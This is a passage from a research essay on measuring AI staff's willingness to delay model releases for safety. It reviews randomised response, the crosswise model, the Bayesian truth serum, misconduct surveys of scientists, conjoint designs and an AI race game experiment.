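The most favourable evidence for randomised response is fairly old. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, 2004) combined six studies in which researchers already knew each respondent's true answer. On average, 38% of people gave a wrong answer under randomised response, compared with 42% in face-to-face interviews and between 46% and 62% with other conventional methods.

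The advantage over face-to-face interviews is small compared with the standard errors of the two averages, which are about 10 points each. The figures for questionnaires, telephone interviews and computer-assisted interviews each come from only one study. Five of the six studies also used conventional questions, and randomised response did better than conventional questions in three of them and worse in two. It reduced wrong answers from at least 75% to just over 50% in one study and increased them from 16% to 28% in another.

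Everyone in these six studies had done the sensitive thing, so the only possible error was a false denial, and the studies can't show how often randomised response makes innocent people look guilty. Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues also looked at 32 studies that compared methods without knowing the truth. On 168 of 226 questions, randomised response gave the result they considered more valid, usually because more people admitted to something. Its advantage grew with the sensitivity of the subject. That would be encouraging for questions that could get an employee fired, but more admissions don't always mean more honesty.

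The Mississippi referendum study is stronger evidence because its estimates could be checked against an election result. Rosenfeld and colleagues used the forced-response version and found that its error could be as little as a tenth of the direct question's. More people refused to answer or said they didn't know than with the other indirect methods, though fewer than with the direct question. They think it helps to let respondents practise first, and to have chance determine respondents' answers rather than which question they answer. However, they interviewed people by telephone. An anonymous online survey of AI staff might have less bias to remove, because respondents wouldn't be embarrassed in front of an interviewer.

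Forced response can also produce fewer admissions than a direct question, and sometimes even a negative estimate, as John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018) found over nine experiments in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*. Respondents worried that others would mistake an innocent answer for an admission.

Suppose 30% of staff would release early and all of them admit it, but a third of the cautious staff who toss two heads refuse to tick "yes". The share of "yes" answers then falls from 40% to 34%, and the estimate falls from 30% to 18%. If only 10% would release early and a quarter of the cautious staff who toss two heads refuse, the estimate is −1%.

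John and colleagues found that the problem disappeared when the behaviour was desirable, or when they merely described it as desirable. A researcher could try this by describing an early release as "keeping a less careful competitor from setting the standard". But some people who would otherwise disagree might sincerely agree with that version, so the question would no longer measure the same thing.

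No design can remove the discomfort entirely. Respondents who would release early are protected only if some cautious respondents give the same answer, because otherwise that answer would identify them. The crosswise model makes this easier to accept because the shared answer is "different" instead of "yes".

### Cheating at dice

To test whether the crosswise model does better, Höglinger and Jann ran an experiment in 2013 that gave people a chance to cheat and then asked whether they had (*More is not always better*, 2018). They recruited 6,505 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Each could win a $2 bonus, twice the basic payment, in one of two games.

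Some players privately predicted the roll of a die and then reported whether they had been right. The researchers couldn't tell which of these players had lied, but they could estimate how many had, because only one in six predictions should be correct. Other players had to roll a six on a digital die, and the computer recorded the roll. Later in the survey, the researchers asked everyone whether they had reported honestly, using one of several questioning methods chosen at random.

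| | Private prediction | Recorded roll |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Players who cheated | About 25% | About 5% |
| Estimate from the direct question | Under 5% | About 5% |
| Estimate from forced response | Under 5% | Slightly below zero |
| Estimate from the crosswise model | About 15% | About 13% |

The crosswise model's estimate in the middle column came closest to the truth, but more than half of the cheating it appeared to uncover came from people who hadn't cheated. The model classed only about 28% of the cheats as cheats, and it also classed 11% of the honest players that way. Honest players outnumbered cheats three to one, so they contributed about 8 of the estimate's 15 percentage points and the cheats about 7.

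The crosswise model got more cheats to confess in the prediction game, where only 10% admitted cheating when asked directly. But in both games it misclassified more players overall than any other method, although the difference in the prediction game was small enough to be due to chance.

In the other game, about 70% of cheats confessed when asked directly. Höglinger and Jann suggest that these players knew the researchers could check the recorded roll, while the indirect methods gave them a way to lie without being caught. This is a reason to ask staff at AI companies directly about conduct that leaves a record, such as whether a team released its last model before completing the planned tests. Randomised response is better suited to intentions, which researchers can't check.

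The 11% may not apply to AI staff. Höglinger and Jann think the false admissions came more from confusion than from carelessness, because the direct question didn't produce them, so a survey of engineers might produce fewer. But 88% of the respondents in Höglinger and Jann's study had attended at least some college.

### Why a higher estimate may not be a truer one

If a method can create false admissions, an increase in admissions doesn't show that it is more accurate. Researchers often judge these methods by that increase, reasoning that people tend to hide things they are ashamed of, so the method that produces the most admissions must be the most accurate.

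Suppose a share c of respondents ignore the instructions and tick one of the two crosswise answers at random. Half of them will tick "same", so the formula estimates that 50% of this group would release early. The expected estimate for the whole sample is then (1 − c)π + 0.5c, as in a list experiment with careless respondents, so random ticking again moves it towards 50%. A rise in admissions of something rare could therefore come from more honest answers, random ticking or both.

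Walzenbach and Hinz used a question about blood donation to distinguish honest answers from random ticking. Few adults in Konstanz give blood, but some might claim they had to look generous. More honest answers under the crosswise model should therefore lower the estimate, while random ticking should raise it. The direct question gave 11% and the crosswise model gave 22%. Red Cross records suggested that the true figure was below 4%, although some residents could have given blood elsewhere. The crosswise model didn't demonstrably reduce social desirability bias in any of their five experiments.

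AI researchers could build the same check into a survey about delay by adding a statement that sounds admirable but asks for a lot: "I would delay a release by a year to halve the risk of a serious cyberattack, even if a competitor released first." Suppose 35% agree when asked directly but only 20% would really accept the delay. Honest crosswise answers should then bring the estimate below 35%, and an estimate above 35% would suggest that many people had ticked at random. The check works only if fewer than half of staff would really accept the delay, which seems likely when the delay is a year.

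Favourable reviews of the crosswise model rarely include such a check. According to Walzenbach and Hinz, two recent meta-analyses reached fairly positive conclusions mainly because the model produced more admissions than direct questions did. Most of the underlying studies asked about rare and undesirable behaviour, so honest answers and random ticking would both raise the estimate.

### Correcting for random answers

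Researchers can estimate how many people tick at random by including a placebo item, which is true of nobody. Wolter and Diekmann (2020), in *False Positives and the "More-is-Better" Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, cite an experiment in which the crosswise model estimated that 8% of respondents had received a transplanted organ and 5% had had Chagas disease, a tropical infection, although both figures should have been about zero. If random ticking was the only cause, about 16% of respondents ticked at random on the organ question and 10% on the Chagas question.

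*A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (2020) builds on this idea to correct the estimate, and its simulations show that the correction can recover the true share. An AI survey could apply the idea as follows:

1. Ask a second crosswise question that pairs a new birthday question, also with p = 0.25, with "I have worked with Alan Turing". Attentive respondents should answer "same" 75% of the time, because only the birthday can produce a "yes".
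2. If only 70% answer "same", solve 0.75(1 − c) + 0.5c = 0.70, which gives c = 0.20. One respondent in five is ticking at random.
3. Correct the estimate for the example item with π = (raw estimate − 0.5c)/(1 − c). A raw estimate of 34% becomes (0.34 − 0.10)/0.80 = 30%.

The correction widens the margin of error, in this example from about ±11 to ±15 points with 300 respondents, partly because the researcher also has to estimate c. It also assumes that people are equally careless on both questions, and that careless respondents hold the same views as everybody else. If some employees tick at random only because the subject of early releases makes them nervous, the correction will miss them, because they have no such reason to answer the harmless statement about Turing at random.

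The extended crosswise model checks for a different problem, a preference for one of the two answers. Half the respondents get a harmless question with a 25% chance of a "yes", and the other half get one with a 75% chance. A habit of choosing "same" lowers one group's estimate and raises the other's, so the researcher can detect it by comparing the two. This comparison doesn't detect random ticking, because that moves both estimates towards 50% and the groups still agree.

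*Controlling social desirability bias* reports a survey of 1,361 German university students that had this limitation. The extended model estimated significantly more Islamophobia than a direct question did, with no sign that students preferred one answer. The data couldn't show whether the students had been more honest or whether careless answers had inflated the estimate.

Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022) designed the study in *More than random responding* to separate these two explanations, and they interpret their results as evidence that the extended model is valid. Their conclusion conflicts with the Konstanz experiments, so whether the model works may depend on the respondents and the subject. A survey of AI staff would be safest if it included both a statement that is true of nobody and a direct question put to a separate group.

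### Using it at an AI company

No public study seems to have used randomised response or the crosswise model on AI practitioners or other software staff. Randomised response is uncommon elsewhere too. Blair, Imai and Zhou (2015), in *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique*, found "surprisingly few applications" after half a century of theoretical work. The closest large example is a Dutch survey that used it to ask academic researchers about misconduct.

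Its main advantage over list experiments in a small company is precision. The table assumes 300 respondents, a true share of about 30%, and honest answers to the indirect questions. The last column shows how biased the answers to a direct question would have to be for the indirect method to be more accurate on average.

| Method | Margin of error | Error in the direct question that makes it worthwhile |
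| --- | --- | --- |
| Single list experiment | ±23 points | About 11 points |
| Spinner, coins or crosswise model, p = 0.75 or 0.25 | ±11 points | About 5 points |
| Crosswise model, corrected for one careless respondent in five | ±15 points | About 7 points |

If direct questions about early releases are wrong by 5 to 15 points at frontier companies, as is plausible, a crosswise survey of 300 staff could be worthwhile even after the correction. A single list would help only if the error were towards the upper end of that range. For academics, who have less to fear, a direct question would probably be better than any of these methods. The crosswise survey's advantage soon disappears when the sample is divided. If 60 of the 300 were safety staff, the margin of error for that team alone would be about ±25 points before any correction.

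Lists are easier to explain, and they never require anyone to make a false admission. But the privacy a list gives depends on how many of the harmless statements are true of the respondent, whereas a spinner or a pair of coins gives every respondent the same known protection.

As with list experiments, respondents who would release early and want to protect their company's reputation can still lie, either by saying "no" whatever the coins show or by working out that "same" is the safer answer in the crosswise model. Publishing a single combined figure for several companies would give them less reason to lie.

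Randomised response would also make it easier to estimate D(r), a person's longest acceptable delay. A researcher could ask each respondent about one of four delays, chosen at random. With 2,778 respondents, as in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the margin of error for each delay would be about ±7 points, compared with ±12 for list experiments. With 300 respondents at one company, the margin for randomised response would be about ±22 points.

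Asking all 300 people about all four delays would reduce the margin of error to ±11 points, but it would protect their privacy less. For example, a manager might think there is a 30% chance that an employee would refuse all four delays, and otherwise expect the employee to accept them all. If the employee would in fact refuse them all, and all four scrambled answers point that way, seeing those answers would raise the manager's estimate to 97%.

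## Rewarding truthful answers and asking about colleagues

List experiments and randomised response give people less reason to lie, but they don't reward anyone for telling the truth. The Bayesian truth serum is a scoring rule meant to reward truthful answers, even when nobody can check them. Its best-known use was in a survey that asked psychologists whether they had cut corners in their research. Surveys like this are the closest tested parallel to asking AI practitioners whether they would cut safety tests short, because scientists also compete to be first and would also be admitting to something their colleagues disapprove of.

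### How the serum rewards honesty

Drazen Prelec of MIT published the rule in 2004. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) describes it as a way to score multiple-choice questions about private matters such as opinions, tastes and behaviour. Each respondent answers a question and predicts what share of respondents will choose each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than respondents predicted.

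Let x̄ₖ be the share of respondents who choose answer k, and ȳₖ the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. Somebody who chooses answer k, and whose own predictions are yⱼ for each answer j, gets

score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

The first term rewards surprisingly common answers. The second is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. The researcher uses α to set how much predictions count.

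Honesty can pay because people treat their own view as evidence about other people's. Suppose everyone at an AI company starts out thinking there is an 80% chance that 10% of staff would release a model early, and a 20% chance that 60% would. An early releaser who takes her own view into account should raise the chance of the 60% figure from 20% to 60%, while a cautious colleague should lower it to 10%. Early releasers will therefore predict that 40% of staff agree with the example item, and cautious staff will predict 15%. If everybody answers honestly, the first term of the score is:

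| Answer to the example item | If 10% would release early | If 60% would release early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Agree" | −0.50 | +0.80 |
| "Disagree" | +0.09 | −0.54 |

The early releaser and her cautious colleague both do better by telling the truth. She expects 0.4 × (−0.50) + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.28 for agreeing and −0.29 for disagreeing. Her colleague expects −0.37 for agreeing and 0.03 for disagreeing.

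This result assumes that respondents start with the same beliefs and learn from their own views in the same way. It also assumes that there are enough of them that one answer barely moves the averages, and that each expects the others to be honest. Finally, respondents must care more about the score than about what they would lose by admitting the truth. This last assumption is the hardest to satisfy at a frontier company, where an engineer who fears being fired won't admit the truth for a few dollars.

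### Psychologists who cut corners

The psychologists' survey, published in 2012, went to 5,964 academics at major US universities, and 2,155 (36%) took part. It asked whether they had ever engaged in each of ten practices, from leaving measurements out of a paper to falsifying data. The team, which included the inventor of the serum, couldn't pay people according to their scores because the survey was anonymous, so it gave money to charity instead. It told one group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were, and told a control group only that it would donate for each respondent.

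| Practice | Admitted, control group | Admitted, truth serum group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not reporting all of a study's measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Claiming to have predicted an unexpected finding | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Only the increases for false predictions (8 points) and early stopping (7 points) were clearly too large to be chance. Across the nine practices other than falsification, the average admission rate rose from 33.0% to 36.6%. The serum tended to have more effect on practices that respondents considered harder to defend, though this pattern was weaker when the falsification question was excluded.

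It isn't clear that the scoring rule itself caused the increase. The team told respondents that an algorithm would judge their truthfulness and linked to the 2004 article, but didn't explain the formula. Some people may have been more honest simply because the team asked them to be. Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024), in *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, conclude from earlier studies that results obtained with truth-telling incentives don't differ much from those obtained without them.

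The survey also asked what percentage of other psychologists had engaged in each practice, and what percentage of those people would admit it. Dividing the admission rate by the second estimate can correct for people who hide what they did. If 20% of AI staff admitted to an early release, and respondents thought half of those responsible would admit it, the corrected figure would be 0.20/0.50 = 40%.

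For each practice, the team took the geometric mean of the admission rate, the guess about colleagues and the corrected rate. The result for falsifying data was 9%, though only 1.7% had admitted it. The other two figures, which both rely on guesses about colleagues, must have averaged about 20% to produce that result, so the 9% mostly reflects what psychologists suspect about each other.

### One lapse or a habit?

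Among psychologists in the truth serum group who finished the survey, 94% admitted to at least one practice. This became standard evidence that bad practice is the norm in science. Schneider and colleagues report an objection from Fiedler and Schwarz, who argue that to get the prevalence of a practice, we would have to multiply the share of people who have ever done it by how often those people do it.

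Schneider and colleagues made this calculation in a survey of 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in four other countries. Respondents rated how much of their recent work involved a practice, from 0 (no publications) to 6 (all of them). If 20% admit to a practice and their average rating is 1.9, the prevalence is 0.20 × 1.9/6, or about 6%. Nine in ten respondents admitted to at least one practice, but a practice's prevalence was on average about a third of the share who admitted to it.

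A yes-or-no question can also make misconduct look rarer than it is. The team behind the psychologists' survey asked 133 people at a conference about 25 practices. Those who could answer only "yes" or "no" admitted to an average of 3.8 practices, while those who could choose "once or twice", "occasionally" or "frequently" admitted to 6.0. Some people who had done something once or twice evidently thought they could answer "no".

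Wording also affects the answers. Fanelli (2009), in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, combined earlier surveys and found that fewer people reported misconduct when the question used the words "fabrication" or "falsification" than when it used milder ones such as "modification". Some practices on the psychologists' list can also be innocent. For example, a researcher may reasonably leave out a measure if another measure of the same thing gave the same result.

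A question such as "Have you ever released a model before its safety tests were finished?" would have all these problems. It would put a manager who once skipped a trivial test in the same group as one who cuts testing short at every launch. It would be much more informative to ask managers how many of their last five releases went out with planned tests unfinished, and how many weeks of testing remained each time.

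### Fabrication in the Netherlands

The Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity, reported in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022), used randomised response for its two most sensitive questions. The team invited academics at all 22 Dutch universities and university medical centres, and 6,813 completed the survey. The response rate was about 21% at the eight institutions where the team could calculate it reliably. A market research company handled the email addresses, so the researchers who analysed the answers never saw the addresses.

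Gopalakrishna and colleagues estimated that 4.3% of respondents had fabricated data or results in the previous three years, and that 4.2% had falsified them. In the surveys Fanelli combined, which mostly asked directly, only about 2% admitted to having ever done either. Gopalakrishna and colleagues think their figures may be more valid because they used randomised response.

They may be right, but carelessness could also explain the difference. If the true rate of fabrication were 2% and one respondent in twenty answered at random, the estimate would be roughly 4%. Every respondent got the same questions, so no comparison group answered a direct question about fabrication. *Estimating the prevalence of researcher misconduct*, a study of UK biologists, shows how erratic indirect methods can be in a small sample. A list experiment raised the estimate for plagiarism from 1.1% to 4.2%, but both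 the list experiment and the crosswise model produced negative estimates for taking other people's ideas.

The Dutch survey also asked directly about eleven less serious practices, and 51% of respondents said they frequently engaged in at least one. Those who felt more pressure to publish were more likely to say so. Launch deadlines might have a similar effect on AI staff. But a survey like this can't establish that pressure causes bad practice, since people who cut corners may be more inclined to blame pressure.

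### Why colleagues look worse

People can say what their colleagues do without admitting anything about themselves. An engineer who would never tick "I released early" might be willing to estimate that 40% of managers have done so, unless she wants to protect the company's reputation.

Scientists report far more misconduct by colleagues than by themselves. In Fanelli's analysis, about 2% admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data, but 14% knew of a colleague who had falsified data. *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices* later reported similar figures from three meta-analyses, in which 2–3% of researchers admitted to fabrication, falsification or plagiarism and 14–30% had observed it in colleagues.

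Both numbers could be correct, because several people can report the same offender. If 2% of scientists falsify data and each scientist knows the conduct of seven or eight colleagues well, about 14% could truthfully report knowing an offender. Similarly, one badly handled launch at an AI company could lead hundreds of employees to report that they know somebody who released early. Gossip makes this worse, since people may report a story they heard as something they know. Researchers could reduce double counting by asking each respondent about one colleague chosen by a fixed rule, such as the person on their team whose surname comes next in the alphabet.

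Projection is harder to avoid. People who do something tend to think it is common, and Schneider and colleagues cite evidence of this among researchers who use questionable practices. In the truth serum example, early releasers predict that 40% of staff would release early and cautious staff predict 15%, whatever the true figure is. The average prediction would be about 18% if the true share were 10%, and 30% if it were 60%. A company with six times the share of early releasers would therefore look less than twice as bad. The serum depends on this tendency, because it works only if people's own views affect their predictions.

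People may also judge themselves by their principles and their colleagues by their conduct. In the Dutch survey, respondents' support for scientific norms averaged 6.1 on a seven-point scale, while their ratings of their colleagues' adherence averaged 4.2. Both averages could be accurate if most scientists believe in the norms but often fail to follow them.

### When people misjudge their peers

Two surveys have tested how well AI researchers know what their colleagues think. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced today's language models. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, then predicted how many of their peers would agree with each one. The team donated $10 to charity for each participant. It analysed answers from 327 active researchers,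 about 5% of those eligible. Of these respondents, 73% worked in academia.

| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| Most research published in NLP is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| Ethical considerations can sometimes be at odds with scientific progress | 74% | 59% |
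| It is unethical to release a system that can easily be used in harmful ways | 59% | 57% |

Researchers greatly overestimated how much their peers believed in scaling and underestimated how critical their peers were of the field's work. But their average prediction was nearly right for the statement most like a release decision, and accurate for whether governments should regulate NLP systems, which 41% supported.

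Some of the errors may come from the format. Respondents chose between five ranges, such as 40–60%, and somebody with no idea would sensibly pick the middle one. Such guesses pull every average towards 50%, so respondents appear to misjudge their colleagues whenever opinion is lopsided. Michael and colleagues mention this possibility. The average of 47% for scaling may partly reflect people who didn't know, which makes it weaker evidence of a false belief than it first appears.

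Averages can also hide errors that matter to individuals. 31% of respondents predicted that fewer than a fifth of their peers would favour regulation. A supporter of regulation who believed this would have felt much more isolated than she was.

For the other survey, reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop questioned about 125 alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend. They recruited nearly all of these researchers through a post on the forum LessWrong and offered to donate $40 for each eligible response. Respondents rated statements beginning "I think" and then the same statements beginning "I think the alignment research community as a whole believes".

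Respondents accurately predicted which research directions their peers found promising. They expected the community to see work on making AI more capable as incompatible with alignment research, but most respondents did not. They also wrongly predicted that most of their peers expected AGI within five years. Roughly two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development, so tolerating research that might advance capabilities didn't mean they wanted AI to advance faster.

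In social psychology, "pluralistic ignorance" means that most people privately reject a view but believe most others hold it. Suppose 60 of a company's 100 engineers would accept a two-week delay for safety tests, but each thinks only 20 would. If they all keep quiet to avoid looking difficult, the silence will seem to confirm their guess. Michael and colleagues raise a similar worry about junior researchers who avoid topics they wrongly believe the field doesn't value.

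Safety teams can face the opposite pressure. An alignment researcher who sees nothing wrong with research that might also advance capabilities may hide this view from colleagues who mostly agree with her. Publishing anonymous results would help in both cases, but it could also discourage people who really are in the minority. Neither survey asked respondents whether they had kept quiet about their views, so the link between silence and these mistaken beliefs about colleagues is plausible but untested.

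Published results also create a problem for the truth serum. If we apply its formula to the statement about scaling, using the average prediction in place of the geometric mean, disagreeing scores about 0.45 and agreeing about −1.02. Anyone who had read the results would know which answer was likely to score better in a repeat of the survey, whatever their own view.

### From scientists to AI staff

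Nobody seems to have published a survey that used the serum to ask AI staff about safety and speed. The serum's big advantage over lists and coin tosses is that it adds no noise to the answers, so the estimate would be as precise as one from a direct question. But the survey team would see each answer, so respondents would have to be anonymous, and the reward could then only be something like a donation.

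The effect might also be small. The serum raised admissions most for practices that psychologists found hard to defend, and many AI staff could defend an early release on the grounds that a less careful competitor would otherwise take the lead. Even an 8-point effect, the size found for false claims of prediction, would be hard to detect in a company of 300, because with 150 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference would be about ±10 points.

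A more basic difference is that the scientists were reporting things they had done, whereas the example item asks people what they would do. The serum can't correct the resulting hypothetical bias, because it rewards a manager's sincere guess as much as an accurate one.

The psychologists' survey suggests how such guesses might go wrong. Respondents who admitted to a practice rated their own conduct at 1.70 on average, on a scale from 0 (indefensible) to 2 (defensible). When the team later asked participants whether the same practices were defensible in general, the average rating was below 0.75 in every branch of psychology. AI managers may make the same exception for themselves, saying in advance that releasing early is wrong and then, after doing it, explaining why their case was different.

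Questions about past releases avoid this problem and can also help measure D(r), the longest delay a person would accept. If a manager admits that she chose to release a model with four weeks of testing left, then she wasn't willing to wait four weeks for whatever reduction in risk she expected from those tests. But most AI staff have no such decision to report.

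## Choice tasks, games and conditional pledges

Few AI staff have faced a release decision, so researchers who want to know how they would handle one usually have to invent it. In a choice task, respondents pick between imaginary release plans that differ in safety, speed and cost. In a laboratory game, players earn real money based on how safe or risky their choices are. Both methods also let researchers vary what a competitor does, which hardly any of the direct surveys did.

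### Choosing between release plans

In a conjoint experiment, also called a discrete-choice experiment, the researcher describes each option by several attributes, sets the level of each attribute at random and asks which option the respondent prefers. A question for a release manager could look like this:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay before release | None | 3 months |
| Chance that the model helps somebody carry out a serious cyberattack | 3% | 1% |
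| Cost of extra testing | None | $8 million |
| Closest competitor | Releases next week | Releases next week |

A manager who picks Plan A accepts two percentage points more risk to avoid a three-month delay and $8 million of testing. Each respondent answers perhaps eight of these questions, and researchers then use a statistical model to estimate how much weight people put on each attribute.

The usual choice is the logit model. It gives each plan a value V, which is the sum of its attributes multiplied by their weights, or coefficients. The probability of choosing Plan B is then

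P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_B − V_A))

If the two plans have equal value, the probability of choosing either is 50%. Suppose, for illustration, that each percentage point of risk removed adds 0.25 to a plan's value and each month of delay adds −0.10. Ignoring cost, Plan B's value exceeds Plan A's by 2 × 0.25 − 3 × 0.10 = 0.20, so 55% of respondents should choose Plan B.

The exchange rate between risk and delay is 0.25/0.10 = 2.5 months per percentage point of risk removed, or D(r) = 2.5r in the earlier notation. For a fall in risk from 2% to 1%, the longest acceptable delay is therefore 2.5 months.

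The researcher can also estimate a separate delay coefficient for each competitor response. If the coefficient is −0.10 when the competitor waits and −0.25 when it releases immediately, the rate falls from 2.5 months per point to 1 month per point. A single survey would measure both conditional and unilateral willingness to delay, in months. With 300 staff making eight choices each, the margin of error on the 2.5 months could be as small as about ±0.6 months, so the method is practical for a single company.

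However, the rate is an average. If half the staff would accept no delay and the other half would accept five months, the estimate might be close to 2.5, although nobody holds that view. The simple version of the model also implies that people would wait 25 months to remove ten points of risk, a delay few companies could survive. Giving each length of delay its own coefficient fixes that problem but requires more data.

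Respondents may not believe the stated numbers. A manager who thinks that safety tests rarely find anything will treat a drop in risk from 3% to 1% as a much smaller improvement. The manager's low coefficient would reflect doubt about testing rather than indifference to cyberattacks. To distinguish doubt from indifference, the survey could ask how much risk respondents think three months of testing would remove.

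### Does the format make people more honest?

One reason to expect less social desirability bias from a choice task than from a direct question is that someone who chooses the riskier plan can say they did it to save $8 million. *Does Conjoint Analysis Mitigate Social Desirability Bias?* (Horiuchi, Markovich and Yamamoto, 2022) tested this idea by comparing a standard conjoint task with one in which the two options differed only on the sensitive attribute, so respondents had no other reason to give. In studies of environmental conservation and of candidates for Congress, the researchers estimated that the standard design could reduce the bias by about two-thirds of the sensitive attribute's measured effect. They called these results exploratory, and the estimates varied somewhat with the statistical model.

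In *Social desirability bias in candidate conjoint experiments*, Dahl assigned 7,059 people over two studies to conjoint designs meant to vary how aware they were of the sensitive feature and how easily they could justify a choice. According to another version of the paper, the designs substantially affected awareness but had no detectable effect on what people prioritised. Perhaps few of them were hiding anything, or perhaps awareness of a sensitive feature isn't enough to change people's answers.

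Respondents can hide their preferences less easily when choosing between release plans than between political candidates. A candidate's race or sex can go almost unnoticed among half a dozen other features, but an AI engineer will see at once that a question about cyberattack risk and delay tests how much they care about safety. If the true coefficient for risk were 0.15 and the wish to look responsible added 0.10, the survey would give 2.5 months of delay per point of risk instead of 1.5. Running both of Horiuchi and colleagues' designs on AI staff would help reveal such an error.

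Hypothetical bias would also make people look more patient than they are, because they don't have to live with a delay they accept on a questionnaire. If a real month's delay mattered twice as much to a manager as an imagined one, the true rate would be 1.25 months per point. Conjoint tasks have predicted real choices well in settings such as elections, but voters give up very little when they vote.

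A vignette experiment may bring the imagined decision closer to a real one. Respondents read a short story in which the researcher changes one or two details at random. Some might read, "You decide when to release your company's next model. Four weeks of planned tests remain, and your closest competitor will launch in two days." Others read that the competitor will launch in three months. If 55% of the first group and 30% of the second would release early, the competitor's launch date accounts for the 25-point difference. The story can also include the kinds of details that change people's minds during a real launch, such as an impatient sales team or a test that has never failed before.

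No publicly available choice or vignette experiment seems to have asked AI developers or software team managers to trade safety against speed. The closest is an older experiment described in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). It gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas in software development, to test whether the ethical code of the ACM, a professional society for computing, affected their decisions. The researchers found no evidence that it did. The experiment did not measure how long developers would wait for safety, but it shows that researchers can recruit working developers for this kind of task. The result is also a reason not to assume that a company's published principles will change what its engineers choose.

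### A race for two pounds

Games replace the imagined cost with a small real one, but only one published experiment seems to have had people choose between safe and fast development for money. For that experiment, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for online research, and 340 finished. They were members of the public with an average age of about 28, and 44% of those in the main analysis were South African. The printed instructions describe a race between two companies for "technological supremacy" and don't mention AI.

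The game worked as follows:

1. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5.
2. Each player earned 1 point if both were Safe and 2 if both were Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
3. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round.
4. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2. Tied players got 50 points each.
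5. A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Players were no more careful with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, contrary to Fernández Domingos and Han's prediction. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. At the 90% maximum, a player who chose Unsafe that often and won had about a 50% chance of losing everything. The second prediction, that a player's taste for gambling would affect their choices, also failed.

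Players in the group with a 10% maximum chose Unsafe 64% of the time. But the team added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant after the team controlled for the players' backgrounds and the pairing.

The scoring may help explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round game against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe can expect 59 points: 9 from the rounds and 50 for the tie. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins the race outright. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, a single Unsafe choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so that player can expect about 99 points.

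The rival's behaviour was a better predictor. Players whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing Unsafe themselves, equivalent to a 70% chance instead of 50%. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their predictions had failed, and they warn against reading it as causal because both players' choices depend on the whole game so far. In another of their models, which allows for some pairs being generally more reckless than others, the estimate is less than half as large as in a comparable version of the main analysis and narrowly misses statistical significance.

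The evidence about falling behind is weaker still, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. By contrast, players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again the further ahead they were.

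The game also leaves out the main reason to worry about unsafe AI, which is that it could harm other people. A setback in the game hurts only the player who took the risk, not rival players or anyone outside the game. The results therefore show how people gamble with their own winnings in a contest, which may differ from how they gamble with other people's safety. A better game for this purpose would make a third party bear the loss, for instance by cancelling a donation to a children's hospital.

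### Models without players

The experiment kept the rules of competition and the available information the same throughout. Participants could not punish a reckless rival, and they could all see the rival's previous choice, earnings, risk and progress. Predictions about how sanctions would affect an AI race come from mathematical models without human participants.

In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), simulated developers can slow down unsafe competitors or help safe ones go faster. In this model, punishment generally reduces unsafe behaviour, even when it isn't very efficient, while rewards work only under some conditions. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy describes a 2026 model in which companies divide their resources between moving faster and making their systems safer.

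These models are useful for choosing what to vary in an experiment. They can't be used to establish what practitioners would do, because the modeller decides what the developers in the model want. Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model, whose four simulated strategies reproduce the broad pattern in their data. But they chose those strategies after seeing how people had played, so the match is weak evidence that real players think that way.

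Economists have run other race games with real players, but to study different questions. For example, Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, varied players' starting positions to study how much they invested in research and development.

### Racing alone and stopping together

The table illustrates the assurance game mentioned earlier with invented scores for how an executive might rate four outcomes. Higher scores are better.

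| | Competitor pauses | Competitor continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive's company pauses | 10 | 0 |
| Executive's company continues | 7 | 3 |

This executive continues if the competitor continues, because 3 is better than 0, and pauses if the competitor pauses, because 10 is better than 7. A second executive might give the same scores but replace the 7 with a 12, because they would love to have the market to themselves. The second executive continues whatever the competitor does, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

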